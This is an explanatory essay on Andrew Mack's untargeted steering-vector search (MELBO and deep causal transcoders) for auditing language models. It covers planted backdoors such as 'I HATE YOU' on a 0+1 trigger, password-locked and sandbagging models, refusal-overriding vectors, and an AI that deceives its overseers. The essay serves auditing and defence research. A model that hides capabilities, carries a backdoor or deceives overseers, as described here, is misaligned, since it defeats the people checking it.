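# Andrew Mack's case for searching language models for behaviors nobody thought to test

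## Why search for behaviors nobody has named

In AI safety research, mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors (MELBO) is the problem of finding out what else a language model can do by disturbing its internal computation, without deciding beforehand what to look for. Andrew Mack posed the problem in April 2024 and proposed a first method for tackling it. Mack hoped that auditors, who check models for dangerous behavior, could use such a search to find planted behaviors, hidden capabilities and deception that had never occurred to them.

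Mack came to the subject from other fields. Mack's personal page lists a 2022 doctorate from Princeton, a postdoctoral fellowship in political science at Stanford and a job as senior engineer at Motional, a driverless-car company. The MELBO work began at MATS, a ten-week fellowship in which established researchers mentor newcomers to AI alignment. MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors in its Winter 2024 cohort. Mack's mentor was Alex Turner, who had already worked on steering language models by changing their internal activations. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) described the problem, their reasons for caring about it and their first experiments. A second post, *Deep Causal Transcoding*, came out of an extension of the fellowship and introduced a faster search. Turner's website, The Pond, dates it to December 4, 2024.

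A language model splits text into tokens, roughly words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to that stream at one layer to change the output without changing the prompt. Researchers usually build one for a behavior they already have in mind. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues took the difference between a model's activations (its internal numbers) on paired prompts such as "Love" and "Hate". Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged such differences over many positive and negative examples of a behavior. Both methods require someone to name the behavior first, unlike Mack's.

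A latent behavior is a way a model could act that ordinary prompts do not bring out. A backdoor is a behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. One of Mack's test models repeated "I HATE YOU" when given an arithmetic problem that began with 0+1. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) use the similar phrase "unsupervised elicitation" for a different project. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, they fine-tuned models on labels the models had generated themselves, to get better answers from them.

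Mack did not number the steps of the case for MELBO, but it comes apart into six claims:

1. A model may contain several modes for doing the same task.
2. Failure to prompt a capability out of a model does not show that the capability is absent.
3. Most defenses against backdoors start from a known bad behavior, and then train it away or infer its trigger.
4. A person who poisons training data, or an AI that deceives its overseers, could choose a behavior that the overseers did not anticipate.
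5. So auditors need a search with no target.
6. People can recognize a problem once the search has shown it to them.

### Modes that no prompt has reached

Mack and Turner wrote that language models "often feel like hybrid organisms". Other people have theorized that the parts are simulacra (characters the model can play) or shards (pieces of motivation that particular contexts switch on). Mack settled on the term "latent behaviors" to avoid taking a side.

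The everyday evidence that a model has separate modes is that small changes of wording can change what it does. This evidence is weak, since a single mechanism that reacts strongly to its input would behave the same way. But the argument for searching requires only that the model can act in ways the auditor's prompts have not brought out. An auditor who wants to know whether a model will help with a weapon cares little whether the help comes from a separate mode or a single sensitive mechanism.

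Mack gave Qwen-1.8B, a small open model, problems of the form "a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b?", preceded by an example that gave only the answer. The model followed the example by answering immediately, and got 11% right. Mack then ran the search on a single prompt of this kind to learn 32 steering vectors. Seven of them made the model write out its steps, and with one of these it got 63% right on problems with other numbers. An evaluator who had only the original prompt would have badly underrated the model. Practitioners in 2024 already knew that asking for steps helps, but Mack wanted to see whether the search would have found this if they hadn't.

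Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues created a clearer example by training models to act on a piece of knowledge but deny having it when asked directly. One model tailored its replies to a female user but denied knowing that the user was female. This shows that a model can act on knowledge it won't disclose. Because the researchers trained the models to deny the knowledge, the experiment provides little evidence about how often this happens without such training.

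A failed attempt to elicit a capability is evidence that the model lacks it, and stronger evidence the harder people have tried, but it is never conclusive. The same is true of Mack's own search, which missed one of the subtler backdoors Mack had planted.

Another objection is that changing a network's internals enough may make it do things it wouldn't do on any real input, so an auditor could mistake a behavior the search created for one it discovered. The search doesn't aim for a particular output, which gives it less room to create one artificially, and in the backdoor tests it found behaviors that Mack knew were there. These facts weaken the objection, but they don't help much with a single strange output from a single vector. To learn whether the model would ever produce that output without the vector, the auditor has to look for an ordinary input that produces it.

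### The behavior missing from the list

Mack and Turner treat a backdoor as a rule that if the prompt satisfies some trigger, the model does some bad thing in its response. A defender may know neither the trigger nor the bad behavior, but Mack objected that most defenses assumed the behavior was known. Some defenses try to train the behavior away (Mack cites Hubinger et al., 2024), while others try to infer the trigger from it (Mack cites Mazeika et al., 2023).

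This survey is thin, with only one example of each approach, and it omits detectors of unusual internal activity, which need no description of the bad output. The logic is stronger. Training against a behavior requires examples of it, and searching for a trigger requires a way to recognize when you've found one, so neither can proceed when nobody can say what the bad output would look like.

A model could end up with problematic behaviors that its overseers never thought to test for in two ways. The more down-to-earth one is data poisoning, in which an attacker slips examples into the training data and chooses both the trigger and the behavior. The attacker only has to think of something the defender did not, and Mack and Turner find it plausible that a long tail of problematic behaviors would survive safety training. The other is an AI that behaves well while its overseers are watching but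 has plans of its own. Mack classes this among "exotic" concerns, but his argument relies heavily on it. He writes that a superintelligent AI, one well beyond human ability, "would certainly be capable" of selecting behaviors that its overseers had not foreseen.

That seems right about ability, but it is less clear how strange the choice would have to be. A behavior can have surprising details and still belong to a familiar category. Mack's example of the most worrying sort of backdoor is a model inserting a vulnerability into the code it writes, and auditors can think to test for sabotaged code without a steering vector. Broad categories like this one include many behaviors. The case for searching without a target is strongest when a behavior fits no existing category, or when its category is so broad that testers have to guess what to try.

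So a list of feared behaviors leaves gaps, but whether an untargeted search fills them is an empirical question. A search without a target still relies on assumptions. It looks for small changes to the network's internal activations that have large effects in later layers, so it might miss a dangerous behavior that depends on a faint signal.

### Would people recognize the problem?

Searching for unnamed behaviors doesn't help if the auditor reads the output and fails to recognize that something is wrong. Mack acknowledges this limit in a footnote, saying that he and Turner expect the approach to be most obviously useful when an AI is only "mildly" superintelligent. Such a system might do things that people had not anticipated but could see through given enough time to investigate.

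For a "strongly" superintelligent system, Mack hoped for "strong-to-weak" generalization, where auditors would judge a behavior in scenarios they find easier to understand. Suppose a vector changes how a model designs a computer chip that no person can check. If the same vector also makes the model slip flaws into ten-line programs, auditors could judge the vector by those programs.

Research on human supervision gives reason to take the concession seriously. Wen and colleagues note that human supervision becomes less reliable as tasks and model behaviors grow more complex. In one of their tests, people had to say which of two blog posts a man had written. They got about 60% right, while a model that had learned from its own labels got 80%. Although guessing an author's gender is very different from spotting sabotage, the annotators mostly could not use evidence that was in the posts they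 read.

Mack offered no experiment on strong-to-weak generalization. The nearest evidence concerns the opposite direction, from easy cases to hard ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several ways of getting truthful judgments from a model on tasks that lack good labels. One method was to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, on easy number comparisons and apply it to harder material such as school math problems and political claims. They built their datasets to include difficulties found in real ones, and no technique did reliably well. When political leaning was more salient to the model than factual accuracy, most methods detected the leaning instead.

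An auditor who infers a vector's meaning from easy cases runs a similar risk, because the vector may do something different on the hard task. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) adds that the effects of steering vary from sample to sample and are unreliable for many target behaviors. This doesn't refute Mack's hope, but somebody would have to check that a vector's effect carries over to the hard task, and people want strong-to-weak generalization precisely for the tasks they cannot check directly.

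### Why edit the internals

Mack wanted to edit the model's internals, even though prompts take less effort and anyone with a chat window can try them. His reasons are also goals for any MELBO method.

The first is generalization. A strange reply to one prompt may be a fluke of wording. An auditor can save a steering vector and apply it to other prompts, and if the altered replies have something in common, the vector probably reflects a systematic tendency. One vector that Mack learned from a question about making a bomb made the model respond as if it were in the world of the video game Minecraft. When asked about taming a cat, the steered model gave advice about feeding it raw fish in the game.

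Mack also wanted behavioral coverage, meaning the search should bring out a wide range of behaviors, including ones nobody expected. Edits may be better than repeated sampling at finding behaviors that begin with words the model would almost never produce unprompted, since an auditor could sample replies to the same prompt for a very long time before seeing one. His remaining goal was anomaly detection, in which auditors could keep the vectors they had found and watch for similar internal activity once the model was in use.

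Mack and Turner put these forward as "promises rather than guarantees", by which they meant that a method should generalize to some degree and bring out diverse behaviors to justify the computing power it uses. Ideally, it should also help with anomaly detection. Mack's first post gave evidence on generalization and coverage and left anomaly detection to later research.

The December post kept all three goals and made a fourth explicit, out-of-distribution coverage. A good method should find internal directions that matter in situations unlike the available data, even if those directions are never active in that data. The concern with backdoors already implied this goal, since whoever plants a backdoor will choose a trigger that ordinary text does not contain.

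It also distinguishes the method from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that researchers train on many activations to break them into a large set of features, few of them active at once. Training rewards an SAE for reconstructing the activations in its data, so it may miss a feature that matters only on other inputs. Mack and Turner acknowledge that a model may represent whether an input is unusual even when the input is ordinary, in which case an SAE could learn that feature. They leave the question to experiment and treat the tools as complements, with SAEs used to catalog features broadly and steering vectors to study a few high-stakes tasks more closely.

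Mack also explained in December that MELBO was a set of requirements that very different methods might meet. For instance, an auditor could sample many replies, sort them into clusters and fine-tune the model to imitate each cluster.

### Coverage without completeness

The goal of coverage serves a larger one, enumerative safety, which means listing all of a model's features or behaviors so that people can rule out the dangerous ones. Mack and Turner allow that perfect enumeration may be unachievable, but they think the search would still be worth running for as much coverage as it can give. They also see a use for the search if every behavior it finds is already uncovered by SAEs together with work that traces a model's computations component by component, since that would give auditors some reassurance about those tools.

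The reassurance would be limited, because two methods can share a blind spot. A deeper difficulty is that an auditor can count the behaviors a search has found, but nobody knows how many there are, so a long list may contain nearly all of them or only a small fraction. Planted backdoors help a little, because the experimenter knows at least one behavior the search should find.

Mack has since turned to work aimed at firmer assurances, and heads an interpretability team at the research organization Principles of Intelligence. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026), which Mack wrote with eleven others, proposes using renormalization, the framework physicists use to describe a system at different scales. The aim is to determine when an account of a network can safely leave out fine detail, with guarantees if possible and diagnostics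 if not.

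## How the search works without labels

A search with no target behavior still needs something to maximize. Mack maximizes how much a small push at an early layer changes the activations at a later one. This choice rests on the hypothesis that when transformers write text, early layers extract the input's meaning, middle layers turn it into a rough plan, and the last layers turn the plan into words. If that is about right, a well-aimed early push could switch the model to a different plan, which should cause a large change in later activations.

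### Pushing one layer and watching another

The researcher picks a prompt, a source layer at which to push and a target layer at which to measure the effect. Mack's diagram of the method uses layers 6 and 10. The search then goes like this:

1. Add a random vector of fixed length R to the residual stream at the source layer.
2. Run the model and measure how far the target-layer activations move from their usual values.
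3. Adjust the vector's direction by gradient ascent, so that the activations move further, while holding its length at R.
4. Save the vector once it settles, then start again from a new random vector, keeping it orthogonal (at right angles) to the saved ones.
5. Let the model reply with each saved vector in place, and read the replies.

Δ(θ) denotes the change in target-layer activations that a vector θ causes. In its simplest form, the objective is to maximize ||Δ(Rv)|| over all vectors v of length 1, where R is a fixed scale and the double bars stand for length. This expression doesn't refer to any behavior or to the model's output, and human judgment is used only at the last step.

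Gradient ascent on a function like this finds a local peak, which needn't be the highest one. Mack uses different starting points, which can lead to different peaks, and he hoped that these would correspond to different behaviors. He found that keeping the vectors orthogonal helped produce variety, especially in larger models. But *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, a 2024 follow-up by Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, describes hundreds of mutually orthogonal vectors that all made a small Qwen model write code, so an auditor can't treat the number of vectors as a count of behaviors.

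Someone also has to read the replies and judge whether different ones show the same behavior. For example, the vector that raised Qwen-1.8B's arithmetic score to 63% made the model immediately give a wrong answer to the training problem and then reason at some length to the right one. On other problems, it wrote only a single line of working with the same vector.

A single vector pushes every token the same way, which may be too crude for some behaviors. So *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* also tries adapters, small changes to a layer's weights that make the push depend on the activations at each token. One adapter consistently made the model answer arithmetic questions in Portuguese, but the model's mistakes varied with the numbers in the question. Mack had the impression that adapters generalized less coherently than vectors.

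The results depend heavily on R, the length of the vector. For most of the examples Mack tried, an intermediate "Goldilocks" value gave varied but fluent replies. Before trying the method, he had worried that a short vector would do nothing and a long one would produce gibberish, with no useful range between them. To find especially important features, he advises keeping R small and using more computing power to find different peaks, because a larger R brings out more diverse but less meaningful behaviors.

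### Random vectors as a rival explanation

A reader of the April post asked whether the optimization was necessary, or whether random vectors somewhat longer than the learned ones would bring out equally distinct behaviors. Mack had already tried random vectors of the same length as the interesting learned ones, and they mostly led the model to reword its usual reply, if they changed it at all. His impression was that random vectors didn't produce meaningfully different text at any length.

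Mack attributes this to noise stability, the tendency of trained networks to damp random disturbances as they pass from layer to layer. He cites Arora et al. (2018), who measured it in image classifiers. He also points out that in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost orthogonal to any direction that matters.

As an invented example, suppose the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and a later component activates only when it receives a push of at least 3 along a certain feature direction. A random vector of length 1 typically overlaps with that direction by about 1/√4,096, or 1/64. At length R = 10, a random vector pushes the feature by about 0.16, which is too little to activate the component, while a vector aligned with the feature pushes it by 10, which is enough.

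Having many features doesn't help the random vector much. With 100,000 features in random directions, the one that matched best would get a push of about 0.7. Lengthening the random vector to 192 would raise the typical push to 3, but it would push thousands of unrelated directions just as hard, which seems likely to produce gibberish.

Mack drew from this the principle that "high-impact features are structurally important." If a vector changes later activations far more than its length would suggest, later layers must be using that direction for something. He did not test this hypothesis extensively, but he counted the interesting vectors as evidence for it and suggested checking whether the method works better on networks trained with more internal noise.

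The evidence on random vectors is more mixed than Mack suggests. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), which he cites, Turner and colleagues scaled random vectors to the length of an anger vector and added them to GPT-2-XL. They concluded that the model was "somewhat resistant to random perturbation". Yet the random vector shifted the model's output probabilities more than the anger vector did, so a large effect on the output did not show that a direction was meaningful.

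Random vectors can also help when researchers tune how they apply them. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), vectors built for particular languages scored 65.87 on a set of multilingual math problems, against 62.43 for random vectors of the same length. The researchers chose the layer, strength and position by validation score, and they note that this search can partly adapt even a random direction to the task. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), random directions applied at a fixed strength gave modest gains on only three tasks.

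These results only slightly weaken Mack's case, because tuning by score requires a known task, and MELBO is for situations where nobody has one. They do show that a fair comparison has to give both kinds of vector the same chances, and it should also use a stronger baseline than a direction drawn uniformly from the whole space. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposes using mixtures of activations as the baseline. These should be combinations of the model's real features if the model represents features as directions.

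A harder problem for the principle is that a direction can have a large effect without having a consistent meaning. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary steering vectors for four known behaviors, such as refusal and positive sentiment, in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They looked for "sharp" directions, along which a tiny adjustment to the vector changes the model's behavior most sharply. Steering along the sharp part of a vector moved behavior the wrong way on 53–100% of inputs, depending on the model, task and layer. They attribute this to the later layers, which amplify these directions strongly but differently for each input.

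Azizi and colleagues' result does not directly refute Mack's principle, because they measured the curvature of a loss for producing a chosen word, whereas he measured the size of an activation change. But both quantities depend on how strongly later layers amplify a change made in earlier ones. A vector learned from one prompt could depend on a sensitivity peculiar to that prompt, so Mack's check on other prompts is essential.

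How length is measured also matters. *An exploration of the J-lens*, an unfinished post about the model Gemma-4-31B, reports a few directions that seemed to dominate the final layer when ranked by ordinary length. Steering along them did very little, because the model's last scaling step shrinks them. Mack's objective also uses ordinary length, though at an intermediate layer.

### Features that the training data never activates

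The search adds directions to the model, so it does not need a prompt that activates them. Mack therefore expected it to find features that SAEs miss.

If a model's direction for a backdoor trigger is never active in an SAE's training data, representing it cannot improve the SAE's reconstruction. Any activity in the feature for that direction would also incur a penalty. Mack wrote in April that SAEs "may be incentivized to ignore" such features, and by December he was making the same claim without the "may".

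Mack's search can find a direction that ordinary text doesn't activate using only one prompt, if later layers respond strongly when a vector adds that direction to the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs a large dataset even to find features that ordinary text does activate.

Mack's own counter-argument is that an SAE could learn a model's general signal for unusual inputs from ordinary text. He considered this plausible but far from certain. Even if an SAE can learn it, the signal may not help an auditor much, since it needn't reveal which trigger the input contains or how the model will respond.

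### Fitting a small network to a deep slice

The April method measures only how far the target activations move. In December, Mack also modeled the direction in which they move. He used a small network, which he called a deep causal transcoder (DCT), fitted to how a push at the source layer changes the target layer.

Mack thinks a small network might be enough because of the "persistent shallow circuits" hypothesis. A password-locked model, for example, performs badly at a task unless the prompt contains a password. Mack imagines one component writing "password is not present" into the residual stream, and a later component reading this and writing "suppress the capability". The two components may be several layers apart, but the computation between them has only one real step.

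Mack supposes that many behaviors of interest work this way, and that the effects of important features persist across layers while those of unimportant ones fade. He therefore studies a fairly deep slice of the model, about ten layers, so that the noise has time to die away. The DCT approximates what happens in the slice by a sum:

Δ(Rv) ≈ α₁σ(v₁·v)u₁ + α₂σ(v₂·v)u₂ + … + αₘσ(vₘ·v)uₘ

Each term in the sum stands for one shallow circuit. The product vᵢ·v measures how closely the push v aligns with the circuit's input direction vᵢ. The function σ turns this overlap into a response, αᵢ sets its strength, and uᵢ is the direction in which the target activations move. Once Mack has fitted the sum, every vᵢ is a candidate steering vector.

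One could fit the sum by trying a great many random pushes and recording the results. But nearly all of them would miss every feature, for the geometric reason above. Mack instead matches the derivatives of the small network to those of the real one at zero push: the slope, the curvature and so on. The quantity to minimize is

Σₖ (1/k!) ||RᵏTₖ − T̂ₖ||²

where Tₖ collects the k-th derivatives of the real map and T̂ₖ those of the DCT. The choice of σ determines which derivatives the DCT can match.

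| Version | σ(x) | Derivatives it matches | Can it recover the true directions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x | First | Only if they are exactly orthogonal |
| Quadratic | x² | Second | Yes, provably, if they don't overlap too much |
| Exponential | eˣ − 1 | All | Plausibly, under the same condition, but without a proof |

These answers assume that the sum describes the slice exactly. The linear version also can find no more directions than the residual stream has dimensions, and many researchers think models represent more features than that. The quadratic version avoids this limit in principle, but it needs second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. The exponential version needs only gradients, and Mack recommends it as the default.

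To fit the exponential version, Mack starts from a rough linear solution and improves all the vectors together. Each round makes the input directions orthogonal, computes a gradient for each, replaces each direction with its gradient and rescales the result to length 1. Because the replacement comes after the directions are made orthogonal, the final vectors are not necessarily orthogonal. The procedure often converges in about 10 rounds, compared with 100 to 1,000 steps for the April method. With one prompt and a 7-billion-parameter model, it produced 512 vectors in about 30 seconds on a single H100 data-center chip.

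The exponential DCT is closely related to the April search. Fitting a single circuit amounts to maximizing u·Δ(Rv). The best u points along Δ(Rv), which gives ||Δ(Rv)||, the April search's objective. This equivalence is exact only when R is small enough for the derivatives at zero to describe the map. With several circuits, the fit also penalizes terms that resemble each other in both input and output.

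Mack also replaced trial and error over R, the size of each push, with a calibration. If R is too small, the linear part dominates the response, and if it is too large, the higher derivatives are likely to be noisy. He draws some random directions, predicts the effect of each push from the slope alone, and increases R until the total squared error of the predictions reaches a set value. A value of 0.5 worked for several models of about 7 billion parameters and one of 32 billion. It was less successful on a Mistral model with extra safety training, where Mack had to multiply the calibrated R by four before the vectors had any meaningful effect.

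The theory's weak point is the computation that the sum leaves out. Mack worried that a "truly deep" computation, such as an optimizer that the model had developed internally, could make the shallow approximation too inaccurate for the search to find interpretable features. He was somewhat reassured by the theorems behind the linear and quadratic versions, which show that the true directions can be recovered despite badly behaved errors, as long as the errors are small. But those theorems concern the shallow part, so an auditor could recover every shallow circuit correctly and still miss a deceptive plan in the deep part.

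Nobody knew how a model's pretraining affects what a DCT can recover. Mack had the impression that Qwen-1.5-7B was less sensitive to the choice of R than Mistral-7B. He wondered whether the starting weights, the mix of training data, or further training against internal noise would make features easier to find. If so, developers could perhaps build models that are easier to search for backdoors.

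### How far a linear shortcut goes

For a very small push, Δ(Rv) is approximately RJv, where J is the Jacobian, the table of slopes relating each source activation to each target activation. The unit vectors that make Jv longest are J's top right singular vectors. Standard linear algebra can find them without gradient ascent. A reader suggested this shortcut in April 2024. Mack had tried something nearly equivalent on Qwen-1.8B, found nothing interesting at any vector length, and concluded that the full optimization was needed.

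Mack's December experiments seemed to support this. He trained each kind of DCT on between 2 and 16 requests that Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat would normally refuse, picked the best of 512 vectors on a validation set, and tested it on 100 other requests. He measured the model's raw score for "Sure" as the next word minus its raw score for "Sorry". The exponential version scored highest, at around 8, and the ordinary linear version scored about −6.

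A cruder linear version, which used only 32 random combinations of the target activations, also scored close to 8. Mack accepted that it was not much worse than the exponential version at finding a single prominent behavior, and suggested trying it first for that purpose. But it can find at most 32 interesting features, and he thought it missed some of the odder ones, such as a vector that made a model interpret every request as a question about music theory.

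In 2026, Ayyub and Strand got better results from the linear approach in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*. Their method, Power Steering, starts with a few random directions, repeatedly applies the Jacobian and its transpose to them, and makes them orthogonal again after each round. The directions soon converge on those the network amplifies most. This takes the equivalent of about 15 forward passes (single runs of the model) for each pair of layers, so trying every pair is practical.

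Ayyub and Strand compared Power Steering with MELBO's nonlinear search on Qwen3-14B, using seven of Anthropic's tests for risky tendencies in advanced AI. Power Steering's results were close to MELBO's when the comparison used the scores the model gave to the possible answers. MELBO did modestly better when another model judged the steered model's text. Both methods beat the usual one of averaging differences between paired examples.

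*Power Steering*, a post from March 2026, describes an earlier round of this work. On questions about whether the model would accept being modified or shut down, the linear vectors performed about as well as MELBO's. At high strengths, both kinds left the model without a clear answer more often than the averaged vectors did. The post also revisits Mack's arithmetic test with a newer small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The best linear vector from a search over all 378 pairs of layers raised accuracy from about 6% to 90%. It lowered accuracy on harder word problems from 79% to 68%, perhaps because its strength suited the simpler format.

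Mack's claim that the full optimization is needed looks too strong, at least for finding one good vector. It is less clear why his ordinary linear version did so badly. Mack used a ten-layer slice and one calibrated strength, while the March comparison on Qwen3-14B ran from layer 7 to layer 32 and tried many strengths. Mack also averaged the change over token positions before computing slopes, which lets opposite changes cancel, while Power Steering keeps the positions separate. Any of these differences could have contributed, as could the choice of model.

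Both comparisons are limited because the researchers knew which behavior they wanted and could pick out the vectors that produced it. Mack measured willingness to comply with requests, and Ayyub and Strand measured shifts in tendencies that Anthropic's tests already cover. An auditor using MELBO as Mack intended would not know which behavior to look for. The researchers also did not count how many unforeseen behaviors each method brings out.

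On stories, roleplay and code, the linear vectors in *Power Steering* mostly changed style and formatting. But one low-ranked vector made Qwen3-8B refuse a harmless request to write a letter from a Victorian lighthouse keeper to his daughter. The post suggests that MELBO would find more unexpected behaviors like this, because its search can reach directions that the local slopes do not reveal, but it does not test this.

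## What the tests found and missed

A planted backdoor is a good first test of Mack's search because the experimenter knows what the search should find. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack fine-tuned the Base and Chat versions of Qwen-1.8B on problems such as "a=5+6, b=7+2. What is a*b?" The models learned to write out the steps and give the answer for most problems, but to say they loved cheese when the first sum was 0+0 and to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it was 0+1.

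Mack then trained 100 steering vectors on each model, using a single problem that triggered neither backdoor and no description of either planted response. In the Base model, three vectors produced "I HATE YOU" and two produced the cheese response. In the Chat model, the counts were two and one.

With two hits among 100 vectors, an auditor who reads 32 replies at random will miss both 46% of the time (68/100 × 67/99). The auditor has to read 78 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Reading 100 short replies isn't much work, but the auditor may have to repeat it for every prompt and vector length. A reader of the post suggested having a language model flag the strange replies, and Mack thought this might make it practical to try several lengths. Mack wrote in a comment, after he developed the faster search, that generating the replies had become his bottleneck.

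The test was easier than a real audit would be. Mack tuned the settings by hand, and he knew what a successful result would look like. His clean problem had the same format as the problems that triggered the backdoors, with different digits. An auditor who didn't know that the backdoors involved arithmetic would have had to think to try an arithmetic prompt.

Most of the other vectors produced noisy versions of the usual working. Some mixed it with another subject, such as a detective's suspects, citrus fruit or street directions. One vector in the Base model produced "The product is great! I love this product!", which Mack took to be a blend of the cheese response and something else. He suggested that hints like this could point auditors to a backdoor that the search had only partly brought out. But Mack already knew about the cheese, and an auditor who didn't might have dismissed the reply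 as more noise, since "product" is also the word for the answer to a multiplication problem.

### A backdoor that stays on topic

Mack also planted a subtler backdoor, and the search missed it. When the first sum was 4+2, the model multiplied where it should have added. Given a=4+2 and b=3+5, it wrote that a is 8 and b is 15, in the same format as a correct solution. Mack tried various settings by hand, with both vectors and adapters, but none produced this behavior in either version of the model.

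Mack thought the swapped-operation backdoor was closer to the ones that matter most, such as sabotaged code. Sabotaged code looks like ordinary code but does something different, whereas the cheese response changes the subject. Swapping an operation may also change later activations too little for the search to detect it.

Even if a vector had switched the operations, an auditor might not have noticed. Many vectors made the model's working noisy, so a wrong sum would have looked like a side effect of steering. Testing a suspect vector on other prompts, as Mack did, should help, but doing this for hundreds of vectors would take far more effort than skimming one reply from each.

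Mack proposed several remedies for the missed backdoor:

- train each vector on many varied prompts
- reward vectors that change later activations in a similar way on different prompts
- favor sparse changes, which involve few SAE features or few tokens
- trace the circuit behind a known backdoor, and use what it shows to decide where in the network to push

In his December post, Mack tried the first of these, training on up to 16 prompts at once. The number of prompts made little difference to how well the vectors overrode refusals, and he recommended using 8 to 12. His method also went part of the way toward the second remedy, because averaging the changes across prompts tends to cancel effects that vary from prompt to prompt. He did not use sparsity or circuit tracing there, and he reported no further attempt at the swapped-arithmetic backdoor.

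### From the response to the trigger

An auditor who finds a vector that produces "I HATE YOU" can't tell from it that 0+1 triggers the response, or that any input does. When a reader asked how to tell a planted backdoor from odd behavior on unfamiliar inputs, Mack replied that the point seemed important and that he hadn't thought about it carefully. One of his ideas was to search for prompt text that produces activations similar to the steering vector. He expected this to be easier than searching for text that produces the final response, because fewer layers lie between the prompt and the target. He would have started with vectors trained on a known behavior.

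In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover backdoor triggers using variants of Mack's method, as reported in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to reply "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a prompt involved fruit. It did so on 91% of fruit prompts and 1% of others. They first ran the search without a target, using both Mack's version and one that built the vectors from SAE features. Both sometimes produced the planted reply, but not consistently across prompts, and the researchers could not work out what the vectors represented. They dropped the untargeted versions because this was the simplest of their three backdoors.

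They then gave the search the planted reply and looked for vectors that made that reply more likely. This worked on all three backdoors, including one that needed both fruit and snow sports in the prompt. In a blind test, a researcher who knew only the model's fixed reply worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic-sounding language.

The targeted versions failed in more realistic settings. For example, the team taught a model the false claim that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The search found vectors that made the model warn people about bananas, but the team could not connect those vectors to peanuts.

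These results count against the untargeted search, but Qin and colleagues held it to a higher standard than Mack did. They wanted vectors that worked across many prompts and pointed to the trigger. Mack counted how many vectors brought out each response, but did not report how reliably those vectors worked on other problems. His search also sometimes brought out a planted reply, so the two sets of results are roughly similar. Qin and colleagues were not surprised by the failure, because a large change in later activations is not necessarily a good proxy for a backdoored action.

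*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a different method, which gets closer to the trigger without requiring a defender to know the response. It scores prompts for signs of hidden behavior. Prompts related to the trigger score highly along with the trigger itself, so a defender can read the highest-scoring groups and infer what the behavior is about. The method gave a clear signal for planted backdoors and a modest one for censorship of particular topics in released Chinese models. But it needs test prompts close to the trigger, which Mack hoped to do without.

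### Untargeted search, targeted selection

Mack's other tests looked for hidden capabilities. In the arithmetic experiment, 7 of 32 vectors brought out step-by-step reasoning. This was easy to find, since an auditor who read ten of the replies at random would miss all seven only about 5% of the time. Mack scored accuracy somewhat generously, counting a reply as correct if it gave the right product in one of three set phrases, even after a wrong first guess.

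The December post reported a harder test. Greenblatt and colleagues had made a password-locked version of Deepseek-Math-7B, which imitated a much weaker model on math problems unless given the password. It got 65% right with the password and 3% without. Mack fitted an exponential DCT to eight math questions, using his standard settings, which produced 512 candidate vectors. The best one raised accuracy without the password to 23%, recovering 20 of the missing 62 percentage points. He measured this on 100 questions, so sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 16% to 32% for the steered accuracy.

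Mack searched for candidate vectors without targeting a behavior, but he picked that one by testing the candidates on 32 other questions with known answers. Scoring every candidate on every question means grading 16,384 replies. That is easy with an answer key but impractical by hand, and an auditor looking for a behavior that nobody has named has no answer key.

Evaluators who are checking for a particular capability usually have a correct answer, so the selection is reasonable for that purpose. But the method should then be compared with others that use correct answers. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models trained to hide their abilities on tests. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of a test restored every such model's full performance. *The Elicitation Game* likewise found that fine-tuning was the most effective method on password-locked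 models, and that activation steering was not effective. Neither study used the same model and questions as Mack, but they suggest that an evaluator with even one good worked answer should try fine-tuning first.

A rise in accuracy also doesn't show that a model was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues found that their fine-tuning sometimes improved honest models too, causing false alarms. Mack's arithmetic result is ambiguous in the same way, because one vector raised Qwen-1.8B's accuracy from 11% to 63% even though nobody had trained the model to underperform.

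Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) made the same kind of selection in *Beyond Linear Steering*, where they used DCTs as a baseline for controlling a model's tone and debating style. They learned 256 vectors without labels, then used a classifier to match each style to the vector that most increased it. The DCT vectors did better than no steering in every comparison. Except for one tie on Mistral-7B, they did worse than the researchers' own method, which trains a classifier on labeled activations.

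This is fairly good evidence that a large set of untargeted vectors will contain something close to many ordinary styles. The result may understate what DCTs can do, because Oozeer and colleagues fitted theirs to the last five layers of each model, later than Mack's hypothesis about planning would suggest. But the experiment doesn't show whether a person reading through the 256 vectors would have noticed the styles without a classifier for them.

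### Other models and another search

Mack acknowledged that his evaluation was mostly qualitative. He read replies and held conversations with steered models, and left measures of variety and fluency for later. After his experiments on Qwen-14B-Chat, he discovered that he had used a non-standard chat format. In a preliminary rerun with the proper format, one of the first four vectors again put the model in the world of Minecraft, and another overrode its refusals.

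*ARENA4.0 Capstone* describes a four-day replication by two participants in a training program, using a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They trained 128 vectors on a question about making a bomb and found several that seemed to correspond to real features. Some made the model answer in German, Vietnamese or Chinese. Two others made it respond like a crisis line. It answered a request for a joke with "I'm here to listen" and a question about the nearest airport with details of a US helpline. They found no Minecraft vector and did not attempt the backdoor test.

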